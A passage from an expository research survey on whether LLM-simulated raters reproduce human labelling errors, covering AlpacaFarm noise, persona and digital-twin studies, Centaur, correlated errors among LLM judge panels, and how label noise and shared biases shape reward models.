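| 13 simulated raters, 25% flipped | 0.43 | Yes | 43% |

The third column concerns what happened as training raised the reward score. With human labels, win rates rose at first and then fell while the score kept climbing. The noisy simulated labels reproduced this fall, but the labels from one GPT-4 prompt didn't. A researcher using only the labels from that prompt would have concluded that training can safely continue much longer than it can, and that picking the best of 1,024 answers clearly beats reinforcement learning, which the human data contradicted. The noisy simulation ranked the training methods much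 as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.94 among the methods the researchers trained themselves.

Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which gives training more errors to exploit. Randomly flipping labels, without using the 13 different raters, also seemed to produce some over-optimization. So the rise and fall in win rates is weak evidence that the simulated raters err like people, because enough noise of any kind may cause it.

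They may also have added too much noise. The noisy pool's variance of 0.43 is about as far above the human figure as the unflipped pool's 0.26 is below it. A simple model shows what rate of flipping would have matched people. Suppose a single label goes against the source's usual choice with probability $m$, which is the same for every pair. The majority of three labels then goes against it with probability $M = 3m^2 - 2m^3$, and a fourth label disagrees with that majority with probability

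$$m(1-M) + (1-m)M.$$

A variance of 0.26 implies that $m$ is about 0.20. Flipping a quarter of the labels raises $m$ to 0.35, for which the formula gives a variance of 0.43, matching the reported figure. The human variance of 0.35 implies that $m$ is about 0.27, and flipping 11% of the labels would have produced that value.

Even at the right rate, random flips would match only how much people disagree with one another. If 90% of raters prefer an answer, flipping a quarter of their labels at random makes the split 70 to 30. The flips are equally likely on every kind of pair, even when one answer is gibberish that anyone who read both would reject. The satisficer described earlier errs only when both answers pass its standard, and its errors always favor the answer it read first.

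The agreement figures don't show that simulated raters and people make the same mistakes either. The simulated raters departed from the majority on 35% of pairs and the extra person on 34%, but these could be mostly different pairs. The study also had no separate standard of correctness, since it counted the majority's choice as right. The researchers did find that crowdworkers and simulated raters shared one tendency, a preference for longer answers. The random flips can't explain this preference, since they favor neither answer.

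For the win rates in the last column, people compared each trained model's answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The model won 44% of the time before training on preferences, 43% after training on the noisy labels, and 50% after training on the more consistent GPT-4 labels. Dubois and colleagues call this a tradeoff between faithfulness and performance. A simulation that copies human noise is useful for studying training methods but is a poor source of labels for the final model.

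Human labels were noisy too, yet they produced the best model. The excess noise in the simulated pool may explain part of the gap. The gap may also exist because the same small group of crowdworkers labeled the training pairs and judged the results, so the model could have learned their particular tastes. Repeating the experiment with 11% of labels flipped, and with different people as judges, could help test these explanations.

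### Personas and digital twins

Researchers can have the model simulate a person by describing that person in the prompt, instead of adding mistakes from outside. A short description is called a persona, and a more ambitious version, called a digital twin, includes a real person's answers to many questions. In principle, describing a hurried rater with little medical knowledge could lead the model to make that rater's mistakes when judging medical answers.

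For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions to create a "digital twin" of that person. They then asked people and their twins the same new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. They scored accuracy as one minus the average gap between person and twin, as a share of the answer scale. They also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether people who give higher answers have twins that do too.

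| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The long history helped the model tell people apart but barely improved its guesses about each person. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

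Peng and colleagues also examined errors, and found that the twins made too few. On questions with a right answer, twins tended to show perfect knowledge where people did not. They also failed to show two well-known departures from rational choice, even though each twin's history included its person's answers to questions from 16 experiments on such biases. In the attraction effect, adding an option that is plainly worse than one of the others makes that other option more popular. In the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular when a more extreme one turns it into the middle choice. Neither effect can arise in a preference label that compares only two answers. The finding about knowledge is more worrying for simulated raters, because a twin that knows the right dose of a medicine won't be fooled by an answer that gives the wrong one.

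Twins did show some biases in famous experiments. They tended to stick with a preselected option in a classic test of defaults but not in a newly designed one, probably because the model's training text describes the classic result. Checking a simulated rater with textbook demonstrations of bias is therefore risky, because the model may repeat the published finding and still behave differently on new pairs.

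More favorable results are open to a similar doubt. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) gave language models the instructions from nine published experiments on business decisions. The models often reproduced the direction of people's biases. Like people, they ordered more stock when they financed it themselves than when customers did, which researchers attribute to a habit of treating money differently depending on its source. But the models' individual decisions had the wrong spread, and often missed the extremes and the separate clusters in the human data. Adjusting how randomly the models chose their words narrowed the gap fairly consistently, while asking for step-by-step reasoning helped in some experiments and hurt in others. The experiments were also all published before the test, so the models may have seen the results in training.

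Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, offers an explanation based on Simon. Teo writes a person's decision in a strategic game as the rational decision plus a correction,

$$y_{\text{human}} = y_{\text{rational}} + \delta,$$

where $\delta$ reflects the limits on human computation. A language model can retrieve the textbook solution to a familiar game without working under those limits, so its $\delta$ should be close to zero. In an unfamiliar problem the model should make errors, but of a different kind, which come from patterns in its training text. Most preference labels concern unfamiliar pairs, so this theory predicts that an LLM rater will err on them in its own way.

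Teo reports no new experiments, and the evidence he collects from other work only partly fits the theory. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, a common textbook game, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. In one study, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of these games, compared with 37% for people. The model was therefore further from the rational choice than people were, although the theory predicts it should be closer. Training models to be agreeable could explain this. If so, a lack of human limits doesn't fully explain how models' choices differ from people's.

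### Does the persona matter more than the model?

The limited evidence mostly suggests that changing the model changes the labels more than changing the persona does, which is the reverse of what we would expect if personas worked well. In a preliminary check for *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that agreement between LLMs labeling transcripts of tutoring sessions depended more on the underlying model than on the expert persona. They chose models from different companies to get more varied labels.

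Peng and colleagues found that their twins' answers differed from the real person's by 25.2% of the scale on average, but from those of the same model without a persona by only 17.5%. The difference was smaller still, at 13.2%, when the comparison was with personas that had only demographic facts. Hundreds of personal answers had moved the model a little, mostly toward the answers it would give for anyone of that age, sex, education and politics.

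In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) used choices closer to preference labels. They took 29 tests in which 2,073 real people had picked their favorite designs for websites, apps and the like, and repeated them with simulated people. GPT-4.1 agreed with people on the most popular design in 53% of 78 tasks. More specific personas made little difference, and neither did simulating individuals one by one instead of describing a whole audience.

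Switching to GPT-5.2 raised the agreement to 65%. This change was larger but not statistically significant, and with only 78 tasks the study could easily have missed a real improvement. Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and none beat GPT-4.1 overall. So the choice of model seems to affect an LLM rater's labels more than the persona does, but newer models don't reliably label more like people.

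In the design study, simulated audiences tended to split their votes more evenly than real people, who often had a clear favorite. Most other studies find the opposite problem, that simulated people are too alike. The difference may come from the method, since the researchers asked the model to invent the votes of 20 people at a time, which may have led it to exaggerate the variety within the group.

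### Richer descriptions of a person

An LLM can predict a person's answers much better when it has more information about them. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI system interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. Given only demographic facts, the model was right on 60.4% of the questions, about the same as always guessing the most common answer. Given the interview and the person's answers to other survey questions, it was right on 72.8%. People who took the survey again two weeks later repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, so the added information closed most of the gap between the demographic predictions and people's own consistency.

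The researchers also measured eight ways in which simulated groups differ from real ones, such as having too little variety. The richer descriptions shrank seven of these differences by 46% to 64%, but didn't reduce the eighth, hyper-rationality, which is the tendency to behave more rationally than people do. Training a smaller model on other participants' interviews and answers didn't reduce hyper-rationality either, and it introduced a new error by making the model too generous.

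Park and colleagues measured hyper-rationality in five games with real money, counting the choice that earns the most as rational. In one game, a player decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger. A person who gives away half hasn't made an error, so the result reflects people's generosity at least as much as their limited computation. Peng and colleagues' questions with right answers are a better guide to errors. The survey questions, where the richer descriptions helped most, are largely about opinions and circumstances, so the descriptions improved the match to what people think, not to where they go wrong.

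Simulated people also react more strongly to experimental treatments than real people do. In five published experiments, the median effect was 8.2 times as large among demographic personas as among real participants, and 4.9 times as large among personas with the richer descriptions. A developer who used simulated people to measure how much padding or a confident tone sways raters could badly overestimate the effect, even if they got its direction right.

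None of these descriptions included the person's working conditions, although satisficing depends on them. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, come closest to comparing effort. People and GPT-4o, acting as a user, edited AI-written summaries to suit an audience such as children. Critics of this kind of task had warned that people would do just enough to make a text acceptable. In one group, every participant seemed to do little more than delete sentences, and the researchers noticed signs of fatigue. GPT-4o's edits for children were 157 tokens long, compared with 88 for people's. GPT-4o rewrote summaries too readily when the researchers didn't first ask it whether changes were needed.

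The real difference is probably larger, because the researchers excluded the people in the sample most likely to be satisficing. Of the 64 who finished, they dropped 18 who took less than five minutes and 16 who left the first summary unchanged. They had good reason to, and less strict rules gave similar conclusions, but a company that buys preference labels may well have such people among its raters.

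### Learning from a rater's own judgments

A rater's past labels might reveal habits that an interview misses, and they come from the task the developer wants to simulate. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained raters, who compared pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset for helpfulness or harmlessness. Raters could choose either reply or "neutral". Afterward, they watched a replay of their session and explained their decisions aloud. The researchers then prompted four models with one to eight of a rater's past judgments, with or without these explanations, to predict the same rater's judgments on other pairs.

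| | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| LLM judges without examples, on average | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| LLM judges with the rater's examples, on average | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Recommended setup | 58.1% | 55.8% |

The recommended setup is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight judgments and their explanations. It beat the same model without examples by 9.9 points on harmlessness and 5.8 on helpfulness. Some of the gain came from having examples of any kind. On average, examples from the rater being simulated beat examples from other raters by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, so the models learned something about the individual.

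The simulations didn't learn much, though. Always guessing a rater's own most common label did about as well as the average simulation. He and colleagues looked separately at the items on which a rater departed from the majority, about a fifth of the total. The simulation gave the rater's label on 36–37% of these. A random guess among the three labels would score 33%, though copying the majority, as they stress, would score zero. They also report that the simulation's departures from the majority tended to match the rater's own in where they occurred and which way they went, which is some evidence of a real, if small, individual signal.

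This study comes closer to testing errors than most persona studies, because it measures whether the simulation departs from the consensus on the same items as the person. But a departure can be a slip, a shortcut or a considered judgment, and the study has no independent standard to tell them apart. It also has no repeated judgments, so we don't know how often the raters would have agreed with themselves, or how close 58% is to the best possible score.

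Raters who often chose "neutral" were harder to simulate, especially on helpfulness, where the correlation between neutral choices and accuracy was −0.89. Among the ten raters who did both tasks, those who often chose "neutral" on one tended to do so on the other. The method works worst on these raters, some of whom Krosnick would suspect of satisficing (choosing "neutral" to avoid the effort of a choice), though others may have seen two equally good replies.

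The researchers also recorded what each rater opened on the screen, in what order and for how long, which would show whether someone skipped the second reply. Adding these records to the prompt lowered average accuracy on harmlessness from 48.9% to 45.7%. However, the models received a raw list of events, and He and colleagues suggest that a summary such as total reading time might work better.

Further training on a rater's judgments seems more promising than examples in a prompt. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied four raters on each of two tasks, one of which was deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The raters also explained their labels. A simple classifier identified which of the four raters had written a single label and explanation 57% of the time, and 96% of the time when it used the average of 50 such responses. The raters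 did have individual habits, but these were hard to see in any one response.

Prompting with up to 50 examples reproduced these habits weakly and unreliably, and training a separate small model for each rater worked better. Results improved further when the researchers trained each model to prefer its target rater's response to another rater's response on the same item. They treated the other response as valid but less typical of the target. This is sensible for imitating a person's style, but the study therefore can't show whether the models learned any mistakes.

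### Models trained on human choices

Researchers can also train one model on the choices of many people. The best-known example is *Centaur* (2024), which Binz and colleagues made by training Meta's Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted people's choices better than models psychologists had designed for the individual experiments. Binz and colleagues also reported that it behaved like people when it ran on its own and that its simulated participants varied much as real ones do.

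*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) disputes the second claim, pointing out that predicting a person's next choice is much easier than producing a whole series of choices. Suppose a person plays two slot machines, choosing the first 55 times, then notices that the odds have changed and chooses the second 45 times. A rule that predicts the person will repeat their last choice is right for 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the rule plays the game by itself, it never switches machines.

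They found this weakness in Centaur. In a slot-machine task where the odds reversed halfway, Centaur predicted choices better than the original Llama but adapted less well when it played alone. In some runs it never switched. The comparison here was with a standard learning formula, not real people. In a second task, people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn. Centaur didn't do this when it played alone, although the experiment was part of its training data and Binz and colleagues had used the same task to show that it behaves like people.

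The third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, measured errors directly. Participants must work out a hidden card-sorting rule that changes without warning. People sometimes stick to the old rule after it has changed, and sometimes drop the right rule too soon. Centaur made many more errors of both kinds than people did. It had not been trained on data from this test, which makes the task harder but also more relevant, since a developer would want simulated raters for answers that no person has labeled yet.

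The objection about playing alone matters less for preference labels than for slot machines. A rater's choice on one pair doesn't change the next pair, so a model that predicts single labels well could also supply them. The objection would matter if raters get tired or, as Simon expected, adjust their aspiration level to the answers they have recently seen, because a simulated rater would then have to reproduce the whole session. Peng and colleagues also tried Centaur as the basis for their digital twins, and it did worse than GPT-4.1, perhaps because its underlying Llama model is weaker.

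*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) takes a more favorable view of the approach. It describes data from recent versions of Centaur as "often difficult to distinguish from human behavior", but adds that researchers should keep checking such simulators against new human data. Some critics object that even a perfect match in behavior wouldn't make Centaur a model of the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls Centaur a step toward a model of behavior without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that similar outputs don't show that the underlying process is similar.

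A developer who only needs labels could ignore that objection. Namazova and colleagues more or less do so when they say that a useful simulator needn't explain anything. But the process matters when conditions change. A model might copy the labels of people who had three minutes per pair and still give the wrong labels for people who have one minute, unless its training data include both.

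## Do the errors of LLM raters cancel when their votes are pooled?

The evidence so far is that LLMs from different companies make many of the same errors, which limits how much pooling their votes can help. The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for majority voting in 1785. If voters choose between two options independently, and each is right more often than not, then adding voters makes the majority more accurate, until it is almost always right. Developers who pool models from different companies hope that different training will lead to different errors.

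### Why shared errors survive a vote

Take a panel of $k$ judges who each err on a share $\varepsilon$ of items. For each judge, write down 1 for every error and 0 for every correct label, and let $\varphi$ be the average correlation between two judges' lists. The share of the panel that errs then varies from item to item with variance

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{k}\,\big[1+(k-1)\varphi\big],$$

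the formula that *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judge models, gives for pooled votes. With independent errors, $\varphi$ is zero and the variance shrinks toward zero as the panel grows. About the same share of judges errs on every item, and if that share is below half, the majority is right. With correlated errors, the variance never falls below $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\varphi$. However large the panel, there will be items on which far more judges than usual err together, and they can outvote the rest.

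A panel of $n$ independent judges would have a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)/n$. Setting the two expressions equal gives the panel's effective number of votes, the number of independent judges who would carry as much information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}.$$

The statistician Leslie Kish used this formula for surveys, where neighbors tend to give similar answers, so ten interviews on one street yield less information than ten across a country. For nine judges with an average error correlation of 0.391,

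$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = \frac{9}{4.128} = 2.18.$$

As the panel grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\varphi$, which is about 2.6 here. Five such judges count as 1.95 votes. Adding four more raises the total by less than a quarter of a vote, and adding another thousand after that would raise it by less than 0.4.

The effective number of votes doesn't determine how often the majority is right. Suppose all the judges copy one judge on a random 39.1% of items and vote independently on the rest, which also gives a correlation of 0.391. If each judge is right 68% of the time, a very large panel would be right on nearly all the independent items and on 68% of the copied ones, or 87% overall. Other patterns of overlap can make the majority much less accurate with the same average correlation, so researchers have to measure the panel's accuracy as well.

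### Nine judges worth two votes

The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models labeled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had labeled each item, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct. A fourth test used 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers from RewardBench, which specifies the better answer in each pair.

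| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes from nine judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy with independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

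The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by 0.2 points. The comparison slightly favors the best member, because a developer needs correct labels to find out which member is best. Still, this advantage can't easily explain the panel's 6.5-point deficit on SNLI.

On MNLI, all nine judges mislabeled the same 51 items, while independent judges would be expected to share fewer than one such item. The nine gave the same label on 319 items, and that label was wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli would expect about 0.02% if the votes were independent. A developer who assumes independence and accepts unanimous labels without review would therefore let through far more errors than expected.

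To predict how accurate the panel would be if its votes were independent, Kohli simulated judges who independently made each model's typical mistakes on easy, medium and hard items. The prediction for MNLI is 22 points above the panel's real accuracy. This gap may be somewhat too large, because Kohli predicted accuracy for each level of disagreement and then weighted the predictions by how often the real panel disagreed that much. The real panel was unanimous on almost a third of items. Independent judges of this quality would seldom be unanimous, so the weighting overcounts unanimous votes, which have the highest predicted accuracy.

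Some of the shared errors are also debatable. For 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, fewer than half of the hundred people had chosen the "right" label. But ambiguity can't fully explain the shared errors. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes, and the correct answers in RewardBench don't come from divided public opinion.

Kohli then tried three ways to get more accurate labels from the same votes. The Dawid–Skene method estimates how each judge tends to confuse the labels, using only the pattern of votes. It lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7% and raised it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing about a tenth of the gap there. Weighting judges by their known accuracy gained at most 0.2 points on any dataset. A third method used the correlations to choose the weights. It closed a fifth of the gap on RewardBench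 but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI by 2.5 points. These methods can discount a judge that errs often or repeats another judge's votes, but they can't recover an answer that hardly any judge gave.

Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the randomness of the models' output barely changed the result. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the error correlation on MNLI from 0.391 to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Earlier experiments found that reasoning can make a single judge's verdicts more consistent, but here it apparently led different judges to the same wrong conclusions more often.

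Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much either. On MNLI, two models from the same family had an error correlation only 0.047 higher than two from different families, and the pair with the most correlated errors was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges worth 1.93 independent votes. Family mattered more on RewardBench, where the difference in correlation was 0.109.

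The RewardBench result is the most relevant to preference labels, but part of its correlation of 0.440 may come from position bias. All nine judges leaned toward the answer marked A. If every judge sees a pair in the same order, that lean makes them err together whenever B is right. Reversing the order for half the judges would remove that part of the correlation. Position bias wouldn't explain the correlated errors on MNLI or SNLI, where the judges don't compare two answers.

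### Do newer or different judges help?

Most of Kohli's nine models are now old. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used the same three sets of sentences with 32 judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. By the Kish formula, the panel was equivalent to 1.97 independent votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI, slightly fewer than Kohli's nine. These figures imply average error correlations between 0.43 and 0.49. The correlations may be higher than Kohli's because the panel includes up to five models from the same company, not because newer models are more alike, but newer models' errors are clearly still correlated.

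Li and colleagues also considered a different use for a panel, estimating how opinion splits among the hundred people. If $h_l$ is the share of people who chose label $l$, the labels of $m$ randomly drawn people miss this split by an expected squared error of

$$\frac{J}{m}, \qquad J = \text{the average over items of } 1 - \sum_l h_l^2.$$

Dividing $J$ by the panel's squared error gives the number of people who would do equally well. The 32 judges did as well as 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. On 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity, a different panel of 32 did only as well as 1.5 people. This equivalent number of people is the more useful measure for someone who wants to reproduce human opinion, because it treats a minority view as part of the target instead of an error.

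Picking judges for their differences helped a little. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them. The best replacements were individually less accurate, but they raised the panel's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points because the strongest judges largely duplicated one another. The researchers chose and tested these panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new items.

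Other tests of majority voting have had similar results. *SLMJury* tried all ten three-judge juries from its five best judges, and the best jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

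*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of agreement across hundreds of models. Kohli cites its finding that on some benchmarks, two models that are both wrong give the same answer 60% of the time. If a question had three equally tempting wrong options, they would agree by chance 33% of the time. When a preference label has only two options, two wrong judges always agree, so the relevant measure is how often they are wrong on the same pairs. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

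That last finding suggests that better models will make fewer errors but share more of those that remain. But mistakes in the benchmarks could produce the same pattern. If 2% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, two perfect models will both seem to err on exactly those items, and their error correlation will be 1.

A different kind of judge can make the same errors as LLM judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. All four judged essays, dialogues and other texts against written criteria. The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors on graded scales from each of seven sets of texts, 84 in total. The LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict as Jev in 242 of 252 cases (96.0%).

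If all the judges are too strict, they will often agree on a wrong grade by chance. To allow for this, Rao and Callison-Burch calculated how often each LLM judge gave the same wrong grade on other texts with the same criterion and the same human label. That baseline was 50.3%, so a shared tendency toward low grades explains only part of the agreement. For Perplexity's Decider, a second model of Jev's type, the agreement was 86.5% and the baseline was 47.9%. More expensive LLM judges and higher reasoning effort changed little, and the median verdict of a jury never clearly beat the best single judge.

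Some of these verdicts may not be errors. Of Jev's 72 most confident errors on texts that several people had graded, 62 were on texts where those people disagreed. The human graders may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. All the judges would then miss those conventions for the same reason, and clearer criteria could fix the resulting errors where adding more judges could not.

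### Are people's errors more independent?

Kohli estimates that a panel of ten human raters is worth 5.8 independent votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, about twice as many as the nine models, and suggests that the lack of independence is specific to LLM judges. But Kohli formed the human panel by drawing ten labels per item at random from the pooled answers of the hundred people, so the estimate doesn't follow individual people from item to item. Part of the difference also comes from comparing ten people with nine models. By the Kish formula, nine people would be worth 3.9 to 5.5 votes.

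Random draws also make the simulated people independent of one another on any given item, so their errors can be correlated only because some items are harder than others. Independence is a reasonable approximation for strangers picked from the whole pool, but it may be a poor one for a team at a labeling vendor, whose members share instructions, training and deadlines and could all learn the same shortcut.

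A more serious problem is that the people who supply the labels also define the right answer. If most people make the same mistake, it is treated as the right answer and isn't counted in their error rate. Suppose that in 20 of 100 pairs the longer answer is worse, but each person has an 80% chance of choosing it anyway. On the other 80 pairs, each person has a 10% chance of error. On any given pair, people choose independently of one another.

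| Standard for the nine people's labels | Error rate per person | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority's choice | 12% | 0.015 | 8.0 |
| The better answer | 24% | 0.43 | 2.0 |

The same labels count as eight votes by one standard and two by the other. Pooling nine people's votes raises accuracy against the better answer only from 76% to about 80%, because the majority gets nearly all the 80 ordinary pairs right and nearly all the other 20 wrong. Pooling a thousand people's votes would do no better. Nine LLM judges that always chose the better answer would all disagree with the human majority on the same 20 pairs, so by the majority standard their errors would have a correlation of 1 and the nine judges would count as a single vote.

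Kohli's human figures are therefore best read as measuring how much people vary around their own majority. They may be close to the truth for simple sentences, where most people have no obvious reason to make the same mistake. Shared mistakes are a greater risk with preference labels. As described earlier, Arena visitors and AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers both tended to choose longer answers, though it's unclear how much of this is a mistake.

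Satisficing can also produce shared errors, depending on how the developer collects the labels. If all raters see a pair in the same order, those who stop at the first acceptable answer will all choose the same one. If the developer shuffles the order separately for each rater, the votes of those who stop early will split about evenly, and the raters who read both answers will decide the outcome. Shuffling doesn't help with a shared preference for longer answers.

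*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) lists severity, halo effects and central tendency among the well-established habits of human essay graders. Severity partly averages out if some graders are strict and others lenient, and it matters little when two essays are compared because a strict grader lowers both scores. A halo effect, in which one impressive quality raises a grader's opinion of everything else, can survive pooling if the same quality impresses every grader. LLM raters can also share such tendencies. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), all nine models shifted from their usual severity in the same direction when deciding whether a comment was hate speech.

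A fairer comparison needs a standard that neither group sets. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, come close by using student learning. Sixteen language models rated transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons on criteria such as how the teacher handled students' mistakes. Trained experts had rated videos of the same lessons. Hardy and Kim defined the error as the squared difference between a standardized rating and a standardized estimate of how much the teacher's students had learned that year, and analyzed what made this error larger or smaller.

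For the experts, 59% of the variation in error depended on the quality being rated and the particular lesson, regardless of the rater. Only 17.3% came from individual raters' habits on particular qualities or lessons. For the LLMs, 15% was shared across raters in this way, and most of the rest involved the choice of model or prompt. By this measure, the experts share more of their error than the models do. This seems to contradict Kohli, since pooling can't remove errors that don't depend on the rater.

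Hardy and Kim interpret the experts' pattern as a good sign, because some qualities of a lesson should matter more for learning than others. They also warn that the two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable. For two of the four qualities in the main analysis, only one expert rated each lesson, which makes it hard to separate an error all experts would make from one expert's mistake. The method divides up only the variation in error, so a constant error that every rater makes on every lesson wouldn't show up in either set.

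Squaring the error also hides its direction. When the researchers kept the direction and included three more qualities, at most about 56% of the variation in the LLMs' errors involved the model or prompt, leaving at least 44% shared. The experts' shared part also rose, with the quality being rated accounting for 69% by itself. The gap narrowed, but the experts' errors still looked more shared than the LLMs'.

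Pooling the LLMs' ratings didn't help in this study either. Counting only the ratings on which three models agreed, or giving more weight to models that did well on a test of teaching knowledge, often made the ratings less consistent with student learning. However, student learning is a noisy standard here. The experts' ratings had rank correlations of only 0.02 to 0.12 with it, and a single lesson is a small part of a school year. The results suggest that agreement among models doesn't guarantee a right answer, but they are weaker evidence about whether people's or models' errors are more independent.

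Kohli leaves open whether panels that mix people and models would do better. Suppose a person errs as often as the models on MNLI, but the person's errors are unrelated to theirs. With the best weights, adding that person to the nine models would raise the panel from 2.18 to 3.18 effective votes, more than any number of similar models could add. But the person's label would need almost a third of the total weight. If all ten votes counted equally, the panel would reach only 2.6 effective votes, and the person would add even less if they and the models wrongly preferred the same long answers.

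## What does the difference do to a reward model?

Fitting a reward model is another way of pooling votes. It averages out errors unrelated to the answers but keeps errors that depend on features of the answers. An LLM rater with the same error rate as a person can therefore produce a very different reward model.

### Random errors shrink the gaps

Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$, and each label then flips with probability $\varepsilon$ for reasons unrelated to the answers. A label favors A if the rater preferred A and the label didn't flip, or if the rater preferred B and it did:

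$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p) = (1-2\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon.$$

If 25% of labels flip at random ($\varepsilon = 0.25$), a 90% preference for response A becomes 70%. In the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that a label favors A, so the fitted gap falls from 2.20 to 0.85. A still scores higher because the probability after flipping, $p'$, satisfies $p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)(p - \tfrac12)$, which has the same sign as $p - \tfrac12$ as long as fewer than half the labels flip.

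Large gaps shrink more than small ones. Flipping a quarter of the labels roughly halves a small gap, but the labels for a pair can't imply a gap above 1.10, because an answer that everybody prefers still gets only 75% of them. If answer A beats B by 2.20 and B beats C by 2.20, the flipped labels imply a gap of 0.85 for each pair but only 1.07 between A and C. No set of scores fits all three, because the gap between A and C would have to be the sum of the other two. If every pair has the same number of labels, the fitted order is still right, because it follows each answer's total wins.

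The developer does need more labels. When two answers are close, flipping a quarter of the labels halves the leading answer's margin, so it takes about four times as many labels to tell which answer is ahead.

Smaller gaps also make reinforcement learning more timid. Developers usually penalize the model for moving away from its starting point $\pi_0$, with a weight $\beta$. The ideal result is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

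Halving every score has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so a developer can largely undo it by choosing a smaller $\beta$.

### Shared errors change the order

Now suppose A is better by 0.4, but B is longer and every rater gives B a bonus of 0.6 for length. The fitted gap is $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$, and raters choose A 45% of the time instead of 60%. A would still win a majority by luck in about 13% of samples of 100 labels, but almost never in samples of 10,000.

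Training then amplifies the mistake. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the true gap would multiply the odds of the model giving A instead of B by $e^4$, or about 55. The fitted gap instead multiplies the odds of it giving B instead of A by $e^2$, or about 7. A smaller $\beta$ would amplify the mistake more.

By Lambert's rule of thumb, human labels should mostly shrink the gaps between answers' scores, while AI labels should mostly change the answers' order. But human labels also give some answers unearned bonuses. One example Lambert describes is prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer influences the rater's choice too much, as one would expect from people who stop reading early. He warns that such biases pass easily to the final model.

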